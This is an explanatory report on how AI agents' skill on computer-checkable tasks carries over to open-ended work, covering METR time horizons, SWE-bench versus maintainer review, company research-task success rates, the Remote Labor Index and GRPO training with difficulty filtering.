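# How AI Skills Learned on Bounded Tasks Carry Over to Open-Ended Goals

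## Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

AI systems that write software and prove theorems learn much of their skill on tasks that a computer can mark, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a calculation with a known answer. People also want these systems to do work that has no marking scheme, such as answering a research question well or running a small business. Skill on the first kind of work only partly carries over to the second. How much is lost matters to anyone deciding what to hand over to an AI system, as does whether the system can detect when a job is beyond its ability.

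### Models, agents and verifiers

A *large language model* is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, first using huge collections of text and then through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and successful attempts are rewarded. *Fine-tuning* is further training on narrower material.

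An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and seeing the results. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking an airline ticket. A model on its own can explain how to do it, while an agent can go to the airline's website, read the seat map, fill in the form and pay, keeping a record of earlier searches. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a score measures the model and harness together.

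The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action, given what it has seen so far. In a language-model agent, training encodes this rule across the parameters. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. The *training distribution* is the range of situations covered in training and how often each came up. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent fine-tuned only on Delta's website and then sent to book a flight with Frontier, where pricing, seat selection and payment work differently. They call the agent generalisable if it does equally well on Frontier's site, which is outside its fine-tuning data. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) sets much the same standard but calls it robustness.

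A *verifier* is a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, such as an answer key or a set of software tests.

### Four questions about a piece of work

A *bounded task* has a stated goal, given means and a result that can be checked. An *open-ended goal* leaves the agent to decide what to do, how to do it, or when the result is good enough. To place a piece of work between the two, it helps to ask whether the goal is stated, whether feedback comes soon, whether success can be checked and whether the means are supplied.

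A software company might tell an agent to "make these tests pass" or to "make this product better". The first instruction is close to the tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them). According to the research group Epoch AI, SWE-bench is built from real repairs to public software projects. The agent gets the code from before the repair and the written complaint that prompted it. The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Tests that failed because of the bug should now pass, and tests that passed before should still pass.

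A software test runs part of a program and compares the outcome with the one the programmer expected, so an agent told to "make these tests pass" has a completely specified goal. If it is told to "make this product better" instead, it has to decide what "better" means before it writes any code. It could focus on new users who leave within a minute or on old customers who have been asking for a feature since last year, and it could make the product faster or cheaper to run. If it chooses the wrong goal, writing good code will not correct the mistake.

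Feedback differs just as much between bounded tasks and open-ended goals. An agent with access to the tests can run them in minutes, read the error, and try again dozens of times in an afternoon. The effect of a change to a product may only show up in next quarter's renewals. By then the company may also have raised its prices and a competitor may have launched something similar, so the agent may never learn which of its decisions helped.

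A test suite returns pass or fail, but no program can measure whether a product has become better. A company can count clicks or minutes of use, but minutes of use also rise when a product becomes more confusing. Even for ordinary repairs, code that passes the tests may not be good enough to use, because the tests cover only the part of what maintainers want that a program can check. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined proposed code changes ("PRs") that agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025. All of them passed the tests, but the projects' maintainers would have turned down roughly half. METR does not call this a basic limit on ability, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human programmer would. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks and found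 that agents often produced code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of thin test coverage, bad formatting or poor general quality.

Finally, bounded tasks and open-ended goals differ in the resources they require. For a SWE-bench repair, the code repository and the issue report are in principle enough. Improving a product might require customer interviews, usage data that someone else controls, a designer's time, or permission to remove a feature that the sales team likes. Nobody has listed these resources for the agent, so it has to work out which ones it needs and then find a way to get them, or say that it can't.

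A task can be bounded in some respects and open-ended in others, and each is a matter of degree. "Double our revenue in two years" has a clear goal that is easy to check, but feedback is slow and the means aren't supplied. For a birthday poem, the model already has everything it needs and the reader responds at once, but no program can check whether the poem is any good. Slow feedback alone doesn't make a goal open-ended, but it makes every other difficulty worse because the agent has to wait a long time to find out that it has chosen badly.

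### Bounded does not mean easy

A bounded task can be hard, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) explains it as the claim that every zero is either a negative even number or a complex number with real part 1/2. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model.

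Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt one. The attempt failed, but it improved a known bound on the share of zeros that behave as Riemann predicted. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) collects forecasts from the weeks before the announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested perhaps 2050 when the announcement was 35 days away, and a week before it, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

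The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof within a day. They could do this because Alpöge had published it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, applies basic logical axioms to make sure the argument has no gaps. Kernels can have bugs, so the communities used several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

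Lean can check that a proof establishes the claim stated in the file, but not that this claim is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out on the day of the announcement. An error in the statement could have left Alpöge with a valid proof of something else. But mathematicians had put the goal into an exact, computer-readable form well before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that included writing a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

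The Riemann hypothesis is about as bounded as work can be on the questions of goal and checking. The other two answers are more mixed. Lean can check any single step soon after someone writes it, but it can't show whether the step leads towards the theorem. The axioms and the library were available from the start, but the new ideas had to be found. A person also made some of the choices that an open-ended goal would leave to the agent. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler case, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

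Opinions differ on how much this result implies about other kinds of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right. Many people plan weddings without special training, while the Riemann hypothesis went unsolved for 167 years, but planning a wedding is the more open-ended task because it involves vague wishes, late feedback and no verifier. Difficulty and open-endedness are separate, so anyone who wants to measure the effect of open-endedness has to hold difficulty constant.

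### The transfer gap

The *transfer gap* is the drop in success from bounded tasks to open-ended work that takes skilled people about as long. Let $B$ be a collection of bounded tasks and $O$ a collection of open-ended ones, and let $s$ equal 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails. The gap is

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim B}[s(b)] - \mathbb{E}_{o \sim O}[s(o)],$$

which is the expected success rate on the bounded collection minus the expected success rate on the open-ended one. A gap of zero would mean that the agent loses nothing when the goal, the check or the means fall away.

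The transfer gap is different from generalisability as Zhang and colleagues define it. An agent that moves from Delta's website to Frontier's encounters unfamiliar pages, but its goal is still to buy a ticket, and anyone can still check whether it bought the right one. The agent could handle this move perfectly and still have a large transfer gap.

The two collections have to match in difficulty, or the subtraction mixes two effects. The following success rates are invented to show how.

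| Invented success rates | Jobs that take a skilled person 1 hour | Jobs that take a skilled person 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 90% | 60% |
| Open-ended | 75% | 35% |

This imaginary agent's success rate is 15 percentage points lower on open-ended work than on bounded tasks for one-hour jobs, and 25 points lower for ten-hour jobs. If an evaluator compares one-hour benchmark tasks with ten-hour open-ended office projects, the difference is 55 points (90 minus 35), but 30 of those points come from length alone, since the agent's success on bounded tasks also falls from 90% to 60%. Comparing ten-hour bounded tasks with one-hour open-ended ones gives a difference of minus 15 points (60 minus 75), which makes the agent appear to do better without a clear goal.

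Skilled-human time is a convenient but rough measure, and it is also the unit of the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Some short jobs are very hard, and the Riemann hypothesis has no human time to record because no one has proved it. People also fail more often when their instructions are vague, so some of the gap may come from the work rather than the agent. A careful study would give both collections of tasks to people as well. The success rate on open-ended work also depends on the judge, and a stricter judge widens the gap even when the agent's work is the same.

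### Open-ended goals and open-ended processes

Researchers also use "open-ended" for something else: a process that keeps turning out new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give this sense a formal definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be designs, programs or ways of playing a game. An observer watches and tries to predict what comes next. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

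- **Novel:** for every $t$ and every $T > t$ there is a later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. If the observer stops learning at time $t$, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- **Learnable:** whenever $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns its statistics and then sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but the second condition fails because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The definition also depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities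 began to level off after about a month of training, so it is open-ended only over that period.

An open-ended process can serve a bounded goal. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human Go players. The rules of Go fix the legal moves and determine the winner. Yet during training AlphaGo produced a series of policies that surprised professionals, who could learn from one policy and still lose to later ones.

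The reverse also happens, where an agent has complete freedom but produces very little that is new. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small language model file tools and a long-term memory and let it set its own tasks. Over several unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models are trained on. It also followed long, concrete instructions reliably but failed on deliberately vague requests, sometimes because it gave up early. The model had only 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. Its failures are still consistent with the transfer gap, which concerns goals that someone sets, whatever process the agent uses to reach them.

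After covering measurements of the gap and the training that helps produce it, this report takes up the four questions in order. The first three are about working out an unstated goal, keeping to it when feedback is slow, and judging work that no program can check. The last is about means, including whether a model can predict its own failures and whether it then stops, asks, or requests the tools and help it lacks.

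## How performance on test tasks compares with performance on real work

Matched sets of bounded and open-ended tasks are hard to build, so most of the evidence on the transfer gap comes from comparing benchmark scores with records of real work, such as the code that maintainers accept or the jobs that agents finish inside an AI company. Benchmarks and real work differ in several ways besides open-endedness, and much of the debate is about which difference matters.

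### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known benchmark figure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) based it on 170 tasks, all scored by computer and nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to take a program that tests trading strategies and make it run thirty times faster without changing what it does.

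METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff timed the tasks that last only seconds. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person skews less than they would an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timing.

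Each agent attempted each task about eight times. An attempt counted as a success if it reached a score that METR had set to match human performance. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's probability of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a person. The fitting procedure finds $h$ and $\beta$ for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one minute to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from one hour to two.

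The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. With natural logarithms, $\sigma(x)$ equals 0.8 when $x = \log 4$, which gives

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.86. Its 80% horizon is then only 24 minutes, and it would still complete about a fifth of ten-hour tasks. This gap between horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the 50% figure reported in headlines.

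The curve describes the fall in success but doesn't explain it. A separate model offers one possible explanation, a constant chance of failure for every minute of work. The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The horizon is also an average across tasks, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

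### From two hours to 27

Between 2019 and early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, reaching 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. As models improved, the task collection began to run out of hard tasks, so METR enlarged it to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the others. Changing the tasks was enough to raise GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lower that of one version of the older GPT-4 by 57%, and shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

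By early 2026, the estimates for the strongest models had become very uncertain. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast a year-end record of about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. METR marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

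METR needed harder tasks, and published results from them on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

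The new study also included tasks that are hard to score, and models are improving on these too, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, the kind of work METR's own staff do. The staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit a transfer gap, since the same models write excellent code. But they cover only a small part of research work, and designing an evaluation may be harder than a coding task of the same length for reasons unrelated to scoring. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was unsurprised by the weak results and thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

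### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues name five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones:

- **Automatic scoring.** A program decides the result, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less need for value judgements.
- **No other agents.** Nobody competes with the agent or has to coordinate with it.
- **Loose resource limits.** Few tasks require the agent to economise on something scarce.
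- **Forgiving of errors.** A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, whereas one blunder can lose a game of chess.
- **Static surroundings.** Little changes unless the agent changes it.

METR's tasks are also self-contained. A programmer at work relies on earlier conversations, knowledge of the code, and knowledge of which shortcuts the organisation will tolerate. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or an outside contractor.

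Of the differences between METR's tasks and real work, only automatic scoring bears directly on whether a goal is open-ended. A task with rivals, a tight budget and no second chances can still have a clear goal, as chess does. So when agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, some of the shortfall may come from difficulties like these, which METR's tasks lack, rather than from open-ended goals.

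To estimate how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including scarce resources, novelty and changing surroundings. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Yet performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones. This is the best evidence in the paper that progress on cleaner tasks carries over. But even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison covers only part of the difference between test tasks and open-ended goals.

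Kwa and colleagues also read transcripts of failed attempts. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. They had become much better at recovering from mistakes. Of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. But half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The o1 failures were on harder tasks, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

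### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a more direct comparison, because the same code can be checked by automated tests and reviewed by a person. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Because maintainers sometimes disagree about what counts as good code, METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and used the results to adjust its estimate. In METR's earlier study of 18 real tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts, and none of the resulting code was ready to merge.

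These comparisons keep the task and the code the same and change only who or what judges the code, so they isolate one part of the transfer gap, the difference between passing a check and satisfying the person who wanted the work. They don't measure how much of that difference is due to the agent, because a person new to the project might also write code that passes the tests and then fails review.

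A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues suggests that this happens. They took five recent problems from one of METR's code repositories, split one in two, and gave the resulting six to three models from 2024. The repository's maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's. A solution scored 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed small corrections before merging, 0.75 if it could be merged despite minor complaints, and 1 if it was ready. The strongest model, o1, averaged about 0.87 on one problem, 0.85 on another, and zero on the other four.

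METR also gave problems from the set to outside contractors. One problem involved a plotting command that failed because a file was missing. A maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81, and both got full marks. On another, which concerned a statistical calculation, the maintainer took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and scored only 0.25. Across the problems, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

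The experiment covered only five problems and used old models. Still, it shows that the time a task takes a skilled person can vary more than tenfold depending on the person. If an evaluator measures bounded tasks in contractor time and real work in maintainer time, an agent will appear to have a large transfer gap even if its skills carry over fully.

### Research work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at work their own researchers assign them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

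METR's formula gives a rough way to convert these rates into horizons. With each band placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and a logistic curve drawn through the two points, the 50% horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon, which reflects more dependable performance, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points can't show how well the curve fits, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the 50% horizon grew faster because the odds of success in OpenAI's data improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve became flatter as it moved to the right.

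Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching the runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. In the broader categories listed in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure from August to October.

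This ordering suggests that how well agents do doesn't depend only on whether a program can check the result. Tests can check much of inference code, yet it has the lowest rate, while communication has no verifier and does far better. Task length may explain some of the difference, if a typical message takes minutes and a typical change to a serving system takes a day. Standards may explain more, because a colleague can accept an adequate summary, but serving code that is slightly wrong may be useless. OpenAI's researchers also still had trouble with agents' research judgement and experiment planning, and found that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct.

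Google DeepMind published a similar chart, though for a single period, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the chart as showing that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. On METR's chart, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of four hours.

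### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work further removed from software. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, game development and data analysis. For each project, the agent gets the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished work. The freelancers had taken a median of about 11 hours per project and a mean of close to 29.

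Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark was released, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Failed projects included damaged files, videos that stopped far too early, and drawings of a house whose shape changed from one view to the next. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%.

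If METR's horizons applied directly to the freelance projects, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete more than half of the projects of median length. A rate of 16.1% is far below that, but part of the shortfall comes from differences in the skills required. Almost all of METR's tasks can be solved by editing text at a command line, while many of the freelance projects require the agent to judge how something looks or sounds. A model that can't tell that its video stutters will fail even if it understood what the client wanted.

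The projects are also more bounded than most freelance work. The brief states the goal, the files are supplied, and the designers excluded jobs that required talking to the client. Only the standard of quality is left open. A score near 16% on such projects suggests that agents would do even worse if they had to find out what the client wanted.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Nearly all these comparisons measure tasks by how long they take humans, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to this. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises METR's tasks and the care that went into them, but calls the graph's premise flawed. One of the tasks is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, which takes experts 23 hours 37 minutes on average. METR uses that time as a measure of the task's difficulty, and then rates a model by the human time of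 the tasks it completes half the time. Marcus doubts that this produces a meaningful number, and also thinks that METR's public posts claimed far more than its technical paper supports.

The objection is strong for single tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that models find some tasks much harder than others that take humans the same time, and GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours show this variation. The measure does better on average, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 83% of the variation in success rates averaged over models. Human time can therefore support claims about a large set of similar tasks, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete a particular job.

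Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's timings come from a very small and biased sample of its peers. In a reanalysis from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. Witkin's criticism is therefore a reason not to take "27 hours" literally, but a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons are growing exponentially.

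No one has tested whether METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could also change the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human participants, the participants' 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours a task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded giving up early on a task that was going badly.

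ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", describes a task by what it demands instead of how long it takes a human. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). It uses 18 scales for features such as logical reasoning, attention, specialist knowledge and how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and beyond, with written criteria for each level. A language model applied these criteria to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

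The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. For each model, they plotted success against the level of demand on each of the 18 scales, and took the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability on that scale. METR's horizon is calculated the same way, with minutes in place of levels of demand, but this method gives each model 18 numbers instead of one. A model might be strong on knowledge and weak on reasoning about other people's beliefs, and a single horizon would hide that difference.

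A program learns from a model's past results which combinations of the 18 demand levels the model tends to fail on, then uses a new question's levels to predict whether the model will succeed. For GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, these predictions were correct about 88% of the time. They were more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task than predictions made directly from the text of the question. In principle, someone deciding whether to delegate a job needs this kind of prediction. But all the questions had known answers, and most took a single response instead of days of work. An evaluator who wanted to use the method on "make this product better" would first have to rate the demands of a job whose steps the agent hasn't chosen yet.

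### Do time horizons mislead about real work?

Witkin also argues, partly from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, that the tasks are so contrived that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Naam makes a related argument from company data. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to score them, and that forecasters then extend the results to different kinds of work. By his calculation, 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and he says the gap is growing.

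METR agrees with part of this. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It also expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. The remaining dispute is over how much of a 33-fold difference comes from real work being open-ended.

The benchmark projection is close to nine hours, about 33 times the 16 minutes based on OpenAI's estimates. Much of this difference probably comes from whose time each figure counts. OpenAI's estimates may reflect how long its own researchers would take, which would make them similar to the maintainers' times in METR's experiment. Contractors there took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so 16 minutes would become between 80 minutes and almost five hours of contractor time, and the difference would shrink to between about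 two-fold and seven-fold. Naam also adjusts for this effect, but by at most ten-fold, which leaves a difference of about three-fold. The 5-to-18-fold adjustment is based on five software problems from METR's own repository, so it could easily be too large or too small for research at OpenAI.

The choice of tasks also differs. METR gives every agent the same tasks, whereas researchers at a company choose which ones to delegate. They may delegate jobs they expect an agent to manage, which would raise the success rate, or tedious and difficult ones they want to get rid of, which would lower it. Their choices also change as agents improve. A researcher who saw an agent succeed at a routine three-hour job in March may have given it a harder one in October. The success rate would then rise more slowly than the agent's ability, which could explain some of the growing discrepancy that Naam reports.

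Ambiguity is harder to classify as a confound. METR made sure that a person had completed every task from the instructions alone, but a colleague's request to an agent may leave out something essential or be impossible. Naam adjusts for such requests, which is reasonable for measuring how well agents do clear work. But the adjustment also removes part of the transfer gap, because working out what a vague request means is part of pursuing an open-ended goal. Impossible requests are different, because no amount of skill would complete them and an agent can at best say so.

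Both kinds of data are rising. While METR's horizons doubled every few months, OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year. If real work simply shortened every horizon by a constant factor $k$, agents would reach a given length of real task later than the same length of test task, with a delay of

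$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 k,$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a 33-fold difference would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Kwa and colleagues' finding that messy and clean tasks improved at similar rates supports a constant factor.

The company data fit a constant factor less well. On the rough calculation from OpenAI's two bands, the 50% horizon there doubles every five months instead of every 3.6, which would nearly double the factor within a year. The 80% horizon hardly grows, and Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% figure rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. So an agent may soon have an even chance of completing a day of real research work while still failing too often to be trusted with a half-hour job unsupervised. OpenAI's published series covers less than a year of tasks that its researchers chose themselves, which is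 too little to tell whether reliability has stalled or the researchers have become more demanding.

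## What training on checkable tasks rewards and what it leaves out

Part of the difference between how models perform on test tasks and on real work probably comes from training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model is rewarded for attempts that pass a verifier's check, so this training improves open-ended work only as far as the skills learned on checkable tasks carry over.

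### How the training works

A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task, and the verifier gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then computes each rollout's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write it as

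$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the program works out a gradient $g_i$ for each rollout, which is the change in the model's parameters that would raise the logarithm of that rollout's probability fastest. It then moves the parameters in the direction

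$$\hat{A}_1 g_1 + \hat{A}_2 g_2 + \dots + \hat{A}_G g_G.$$

Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about 1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. Other results for a group of eight follow in the same way:

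| Rollouts that pass | Mean reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

When only one of the eight rollouts passes, or only one fails, that rollout has a strong effect on the update. But if all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that all eight get the same result is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but 92% for one it solves once in a hundred tries.

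The advantage also applies to the rollout as a whole. If an agent wastes an hour on a dead end, recovers and passes, the update makes the dead end more likely along with the recovery.

### Keeping tasks of middling difficulty

Developers filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard because such tasks waste computing time. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training recipe from Amazon. The recipe fine-tunes a freely available 106-billion-parameter model on about nine million examples, then applies seven stages of reinforcement learning covering reasoning, competitive programming, instruction following, general tool use, command-line work, web search and the quality of open-ended answers.

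The reasoning stage has two filters. One removes problems that another strong model never solves, since their answer keys may be wrong. The other removes problems that the model being trained solves either never or more than 80% of the time. This second filter is run again during training, so as the model improves, problems it once never solved become usable and the difficulty rises automatically. The programming stage, by contrast, keeps problems that the model hasn't yet solved, in case a later attempt succeeds.

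Filtering can remove most of the questions. For the web-search stage, Chang and colleagues began with 36,614 questions and dropped about a quarter because the model could answer them without searching. The model then tried each remaining question eight times with its tools. It solved 31.4% of them every time and never solved 15.5%. The researchers kept only those it solved one to three times, which left about 2,200.

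### Behaviour that earns no reward

After filtering, nearly every training task has a known solution that the agent can reach with its tools. Training therefore doesn't reward several things that matter for open-ended goals. For instance, each rollout begins with a task, so the agent never chooses what to work on, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the task was worth doing.

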